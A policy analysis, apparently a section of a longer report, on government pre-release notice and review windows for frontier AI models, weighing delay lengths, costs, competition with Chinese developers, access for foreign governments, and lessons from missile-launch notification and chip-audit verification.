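A company can call information sensitive to avoid embarrassment. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter to Altman complaining that OpenAI had failed to release the incident logs Casar had asked for. Casar thought the answers he did get revealed significant security errors, including poor isolation of the models during tests. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit, and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

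OpenAI might have had a good reason to withhold some of the logs, since attackers could learn from them how to repeat the break-in. But neither the public nor a senator can judge whether the reason was good without seeing the logs. This is a strong argument for letting an evaluator with full access check what a company withholds, provided the company can't choose the evaluator or limit what it reads.

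Officials also have reasons to hide notices. If a safety institute receives a warning about Heron and does nothing, and somebody then uses Heron to attack a hospital, the institute and the developer would both want to keep the notice secret. Confidentiality rules written to protect trade secrets would make it easier to hide.

The American government has lately become harder to check. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The group Protect Democracy had to request the August framework under freedom of information law and then sue. The government responded with 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

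Delayed publication would deal with much of this at little risk, because the least dangerous parts of a notice are also the first to lose their value to rivals. Three months after Heron's release, a rival would gain almost nothing from knowing its launch date. The government could then publish the date it received the notice, which officials read it and how they replied, while keeping training methods and unfixed flaws secret. A congressional committee or an inspector general could read the rest.

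Developers would know that some of what they wrote would become public, and a few might write less. The law could limit this by specifying in advance which parts the government will publish. A company has little reason to be less candid about its test results if it knows the government will publish only its dates and the officials' replies.

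## How long the wait should be, and what delay costs

A longer notice window gives officials more time to act, but it also delays the developer and makes a leak more likely. The right length depends on what the recipient plans to do. An official can read a short notice in an afternoon and a safety report in a few days. Testing a model takes weeks, and repairing the software that hospitals and banks rely on can take months.

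### How long tests take

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AISI published in October 2024, divides the institute's tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. Tests that add manual work, such as devising new attacks, take one to two weeks. The deepest tests can take several weeks. They use full expert red-teaming and sometimes measure how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a model with worrying results at every stage could easily need more than 30 days of testing.

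Testers have often had much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The British institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with each. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release. These cases may not be typical, since many developers disclose no access times.

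The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. A 14-day window contains only ten business days, while a 30-day window contains 20 to 22, which is just enough if the testers have a working copy on the first day.

Officials can answer a narrow question faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. But the testers ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the tests in April and published the results on 1 May, so the evaluation took a month at most.

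Extra time doesn't help when the right test doesn't exist. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network. AISI could not tell whether the model would get into a well-defended one, because its simulated networks had no active defenders. Institutes can build harder tests before any notice arrives, so this is a better argument for funding the institutes than for lengthening the wait.

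### Comparing 14, 30 and 90 days

Major releases now come close together. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The average gap was 66 days.

| | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business days | 10 | 20 to 22 | About 64 |
| Share of Anthropic's average gap between models | 21% | 45% | 136% |
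| What testers could finish | Automated tests and a report | Manual tests and some expert red-teaming | The deepest tests, with time to fix faults |
| Models under review at once, if five developers kept Anthropic's pace | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The 90-day window in the May draft of the executive order would have been longer than the two months between Anthropic's model releases. The company could still have kept that pace, because every model would have been delayed by the same 90 days. But officials would have had to review several models at once. If they had enough staff for only two or three, a queue would have formed and the wait would have exceeded 90 days.

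The delay also depends on when the review starts. Heron, the hypothetical model, finishes training on 26 May, and its developer wants to give it to trusted partners on 1 September. If officials got Heron by 3 June, they could complete a 90-day review alongside the developer's own tests without delaying the partners' access. If they got it only on 1 September, after the developer had finished testing, the partners would have to wait until 30 November.

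The disadvantage of starting the review early is that the safeguards are unfinished and the model may still change. A developer could give officials an early version so they can measure its abilities, then the final version a week or two before launch so they can check the safeguards. The American framework's preference for nearly finished models makes the review more likely to delay the launch.

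### The price of waiting

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Over a wait of t days, that cost falls by a factor of 13^(t/365), which erodes a model's price advantage.

The rate at which costs fall varies a great deal. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics competition.

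| Yearly fall in cost | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (one mathematics test) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 13-fold (Epoch's average) | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| 75-fold (Epoch, for a newly reached score) | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.90 |

At the average rate, work that costs $1 when the window opens costs 81 cents after 30 days and 53 cents after 90. A developer with a new frontier model probably faces a rate closer to the one in the bottom row.

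The figures measure what customers pay for a fixed level of performance, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide even to that. It doesn't follow that a 30-day wait does 23 per cent more harm than no wait. A hospital that gets Heron a month late loses a month of whatever Heron does better than its current model.

How much a delay costs the developer depends on whether the next model is delayed too. Suppose a new model, Heron, would earn an extra $100 million a month for six months, until its successor replaces it. If Heron launches 30 days late and the successor launches on time, the developer loses about $100 million. If the successor is also 30 days late, Heron still earns the full $600 million, but a month later, which costs the developer about $5 million at an annual interest rate of 10 per cent. This assumes that customers don't switch to a rival in the meantime.

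The calculation also leaves out the effect of a wait on prices, which fall partly because companies release cheaper models. Epoch's example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched an early 2025 model on a science test for about 1/725 of the cost. OpenAI held Luna back for 13 days along with the other GPT-5.6 models. If every cheap model had to wait, customers would pay the old prices for longer.

An unplanned halt can hurt customers more than a planned wait of the same length. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "went dark worldwide" (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), businesses lost a tool they were already using, which doesn't happen when a company plans for a review before launch.

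### Whether Chinese rivals and big companies gain

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. How much a delay helps them depends on how far behind they are. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

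Kimi K3 then made the lead look smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. But K3 did much worse in the government tests. It never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier.

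A 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month one. A 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead. Competition is therefore a fairly weak argument against a wait of 14 or 30 days and a much stronger one against 90. During either wait, the developer loses time in the market but can keep using the model to build the next one. A wait before internal use, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed before a developer uses a model to build its successor, could set the developer back further because the delay might repeat with every generation.

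Chinese companies also wait for approval at home, and *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both China and the United States as tightening their control over frontier models. But an American developer could lose customers in other countries, where Chinese companies can release a model without approval.

A later release might even slow some rivals. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics think tank ICLE, reports a White House adviser's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. A company can't copy a model this way until it has access to it. But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when K3 came out, so the allegation needs more evidence than the government has published.

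In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier developers keep cutting the cost of a given level of performance. If so, officials should avoid delaying cheap models that add no dangerous ability. A sensible rule might make a company delay its strongest model but let it release smaller versions immediately.

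Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), expects large companies to absorb a review more easily than small ones. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million left would use a sixth of its money during a 30-day wait. But few companies that small train frontier models, and the American framework exempts open models. Officials could spare most of the other small developers the wait by promising to say within a few days whether a model is covered.

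### Whether defenders gain

Defenders can use a delay to fix flaws only if they have access to the model or learn what flaws it has found. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30-day period comes before trusted partners get the model, so hospitals and banks wait along with everyone else. George Ng, a technology executive quoted by TechTarget, expects most business users to notice little difference but thinks people in cybersecurity and defence may be more sensitive to delays.

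Officials could pass on what they find. BGR says the order also creates a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. A better arrangement would be to check quickly that the partners can protect the model, then give them access for most of the time before public release. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview when it extended access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries while keeping the model from the public, but most hospitals and small banks were not included. ICLE argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread more widely.

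Thirty days is a short time to repair software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the maker meets the deadline, users get another 30 days to install the fix. By that standard, defenders who received Heron on 1 September could not count on repairing everything before the public release on 1 October. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that British officials have been preparing for a possible "vulnerability patch wave".

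Holding back one model also helps only until others catch up. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten, and anyone could download it by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the simulation too, though those had safeguards. Defenders therefore gained less than four months to prepare for attacks of this kind.

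Attackers' tools also improve during a wait. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90. A very long wait could leave defenders preparing for a model that is no longer the main threat.

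### Windows that vary with risk

A fixed window is easy to plan around, but it is too long for most models and too short for the most dangerous ones. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, is quoted in Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* as wanting reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". According to the James Madison Institute, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed that labs voluntarily give CAISI access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release.

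Tiers modelled on AISI's could combine short and long waits. Every covered model could wait 14 days while officials ran automated tests. If they found something worrying, they could extend the wait to 30 days, or to 90 for a serious danger. Suppose 80 per cent of models needed only 14 days, 15 per cent needed 30 and 5 per cent needed 90. The average wait would be about 20 days, shorter than a fixed 30-day wait, and officials would still have 90 days for the worst cases.

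The main weakness is that a quick test can miss a danger that a longer one would find. AISI itself considers it an open question how far lower-tier results can stand in for higher-tier ones. Officials could reduce this risk by giving the longer tests to some randomly chosen models, whatever the quick tests showed.

A variable window would also make it harder for a developer to choose a launch date. If Heron's developer handed the model over on 18 August for a preview on 1 September, a bad result could push the preview back to 16 November. The developer could avoid this by handing Heron over in early June, so a variable window would reward companies for giving notice early. Officials might also extend a wait for political reasons or because they are short of staff, so each extension would need written reasons and an end date.

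Urgent security fixes need an exception, as they do under a notice rule for safety frameworks, so that the developer can act first and tell officials afterwards. Project Zero makes a similar distinction by giving a software maker only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

A company might try to pass off a more capable model as a security update. To prevent this, the exception for security updates could cover only changes that make a model refuse more requests or that fix a specific fault. An update that included new tools, such as web search, or further training for a particular field would have to wait, because AISI lists both among the changes that may justify new tests.

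## Notice to more than one government

A few companies in the United States and China build the strongest models, but attackers can use those models against people anywhere. If Heron's developer warns only the American government that the model can break into hospital networks, American officials can help American hospitals. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software, but the French government will have no warning to act on until the public release.

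Most governments have little power to demand a warning. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that firms beyond Britain's legal reach develop most of the advanced models, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models before release. The EU's notification rule mainly binds companies that put a model on the European market. A developer that keeps a model away from European customers may therefore not have to notify the EU, even if the model could do great damage in Europe.

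### Who got Mythos outside the United States

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly on 7 April 2026, so every government soon knew the model existed. They disagreed about who should be able to use it.

Britain had the best access at first. AISI tested the model and published its results that month. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, had only talked with Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it.

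The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber model, without success. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission and Anthropic had held four or five meetings by mid-May, and that American officials opposed wider access on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". OpenAI was meanwhile sharing its own cyber model with the Commission's AI Office.

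Some foreign banks also sought access to Anthropic's Mythos through American officials. Japan's three largest banks asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for access when he visited Japan in May, by which time several American banks already had the model. The Japanese government had made the same request, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected the three banks to have the model by the end of the month.

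Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview in June by expanding Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) did not name the countries involved, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic also invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would have been the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

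The export-control directive of 12 June interrupted this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview. But on 1 July the Commission said that ENISA's invitation had still not led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode an example of what can happen with "overreliance on certain models", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

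A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after the first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra, while Mythos was still restricted.

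The Commission may have got its way by threatening to use its legal powers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said in May it would, if necessary, ensure it received Mythos once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. But the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and nobody has published evidence that the threat was decisive.

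### Whether the American framework restricts sharing

Britain lost its advantage on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that AISI had been running the previous version, Mythos 5, as recently as July.

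The likely reason emerged three weeks later. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

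In October the administration dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had versions of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards turned off. The institute's summary doesn't give the date it received them.

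Two days after the *Telegraph* story, Conner asked in the online journal *Lawfare* whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders can't tell. Executive Order 14409 contains no such ban, but it lets officials help choose the trusted partners, and Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one. CNBC reported in July that the companies' partner lists would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

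The answer may matter less than it seems, because officials restricted sharing with Britain in September without citing a published rule and could do so again. The reported reversal concerned only Britain, so a developer that wants to brief the EU or Japan still can't be sure whether it is allowed to.

A rule giving the American government first access to a model is much milder than one giving it exclusive access before release. Officials could receive Heron on 2 August and finish their review by 1 September, when the trusted partners get it. If AISI also got the model on 1 September, it would have 30 days before the public release, enough for most of its tests. If it had to wait for the public release on 1 October, it would get Heron on the same day as any attacker with an account.

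### Arguments for and against wider notice

The best argument for telling more governments is that countries use the same software. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the code of most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people, and many of those partners supply organisations around the world. If a Japanese bank finds and reports a flaw in a common database program, American banks benefit from the fix too.

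Chatham House adds that shutting out allied safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence governments would need during one. Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set controls on such technology rather than have them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Governments that fear another sudden cutoff have a reason to buy Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off from abroad.

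One argument against notifying more than one government is that every extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, thought Anthropic might be giving access only to the best outside testers for this reason. He said AISI had a proven record, while the EU AI Office was "an unknown quantity". A foreign government might also pass information to its own companies or to its intelligence service, which a developer can't easily sue.

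Governments may also want to keep an advantage. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into computers through an unknown flaw loses access once someone fixes it, so it has a reason not to tell even friendly countries about the flaw. No public evidence shows that this motive influenced the decisions about Mythos.

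Governments may also have to bargain for early access. The EU and the United States have been planning a dialogue covering frontier models and chip supplies, according to Axios, and the European side has insisted that its laws are not up for negotiation. If access depends on such talks, the countries that concede most will get the earliest warnings, even if other countries have more vulnerable hospitals.

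Most of these objections apply to sharing the model itself or detailed test results, and are much weaker against a short warning. The American government could tell 30 allies in August that a model unusually good at attacking medical devices would be public on 1 October. A leak would reveal only a launch date and a general ability. The allies could at least get hospitals to install overdue updates and put emergency teams on call.

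### Notice of missile launches

Rivals have exchanged advance notice of dangerous activities before. On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines. Each side feared that the other might mistake a test for an attack.

Notice of a missile launch is due at least 24 hours ahead and gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no second notice. For a submarine launch, the sender only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which warns the other side without revealing exactly where the submarine is. Dedicated centres in the two capitals exchange the notices.

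The 1988 agreement has lasted. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's duty to send launch notices, and when it suspended the New START treaty on nuclear arms in 2023, it said it would keep sending them.

More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, and to make yearly declarations about their missile policies. The code is not legally binding, sets no minimum lead time and has no inspectors.

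Compliance has been patchier. Russia suspended its notices under the code in 2008, and the United States did not begin sending notices until about 2010. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan never joined. China did warn the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but Japan said it had received no warning.

A notice can also reach a government but not the people there who need it. Norway told Russia weeks beforehand about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. A warning about Heron could fail in the same way if it reached a foreign ministry but not the national cybersecurity agency.

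### Checking an AI notice

Missile notices work partly because the recipient can check them. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's exhaust within minutes of launch, and radar can follow the missile to where it lands. Governments therefore gain little by hiding a launch or lying about it, and the checks don't require them to reveal how their missiles work.

A public release of an AI model is just as easy to check. If a developer promises 30 days' notice and releases the model after ten, every government that received the notice can see that the promise was broken. Foreign testers can also compare the model's abilities with the description in the notice, although by then it is too late to prepare.

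Training is much harder to observe, and internal deployment is harder still. Heron's 100,000 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, counting their cooling, and satellites could probably spot a site of that size. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Suppose a developer declares 20,000 chips idle but secretly trains on 2,000 of them. Each puzzle has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a busy chip, so 30 puzzles would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of reaching at least one. At the speed of Heron's chips, the secret run would need about 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor would have time to repeat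 the test.

The auditor learns nothing about the work itself. This protects trade secrets, but if the developer says that the chips are serving customers, the puzzles show only that the chips are busy. The auditor must also know where the chips are, so Belfield would give advanced chips unique identities, record them in a registry and track them through random audits. That could work for chips bought openly, but less well for chips that are smuggled or that a country makes for itself.

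### Proposals for notice between states

In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Venice and proposed that national safety authorities agree on common rules for registering models, disclosing information and reporting incidents. The international agency Belfield proposes would go further. It would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, and would first run tests, then set safeguards, and finally monitor compliance and inspect data centres.

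The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Belfield uses as a model, has had trouble getting early notice of new nuclear plants. It once asked countries to report a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but later asked them to report as soon as they decided to build. Iran said in 2007 that it would go back to the older rule, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that had been under construction for years. Inspectors could then visit the plant, but they had lost most of the warning time. An AI agency would face a similar dispute over whether a training run begins when managers approve it or when the chips start running.

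Belfield would reward members with advanced chips. China might welcome these, but the United States would have to relax the export controls it uses to slow Chinese developers. The reward also becomes less valuable as China makes better chips of its own.

A narrower deal between the United States and China would be easier to negotiate but would still face objections. Notice of a missile launch reassures the country that receives it, but news that a rival is training a much larger model could lead that country to speed up its own work. No federal law now requires American developers to report training runs, so officials may have no information to share. Even if developers did report them, trade secret laws might stop officials from passing the reports to China.

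Notice of open releases looks more promising, because nobody can recall published weights and both governments have reason to fear criminals who use them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided an unplanned trial in July 2026, when British and American testers published a first assessment in the eleven days between its online launch and the release of its weights. A deal could fix that gap at, say, 30 days. American developers would have to give Beijing the same notice, which would affect them little while they keep their strongest models closed. Chinese developers publish more weights and might reasonably call the terms lopsided.

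Wider agreements are further off. Chatham House sees promising signs of future talks between Washington and Beijing, but expects their rivalry to make agreement on safety difficult. It also says that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to the United Nations, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

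A convention without the United States and China would bind few frontier developers. Its members could still promise to share any warning one of them received, but developers might then stop warning that member, knowing the others would hear.
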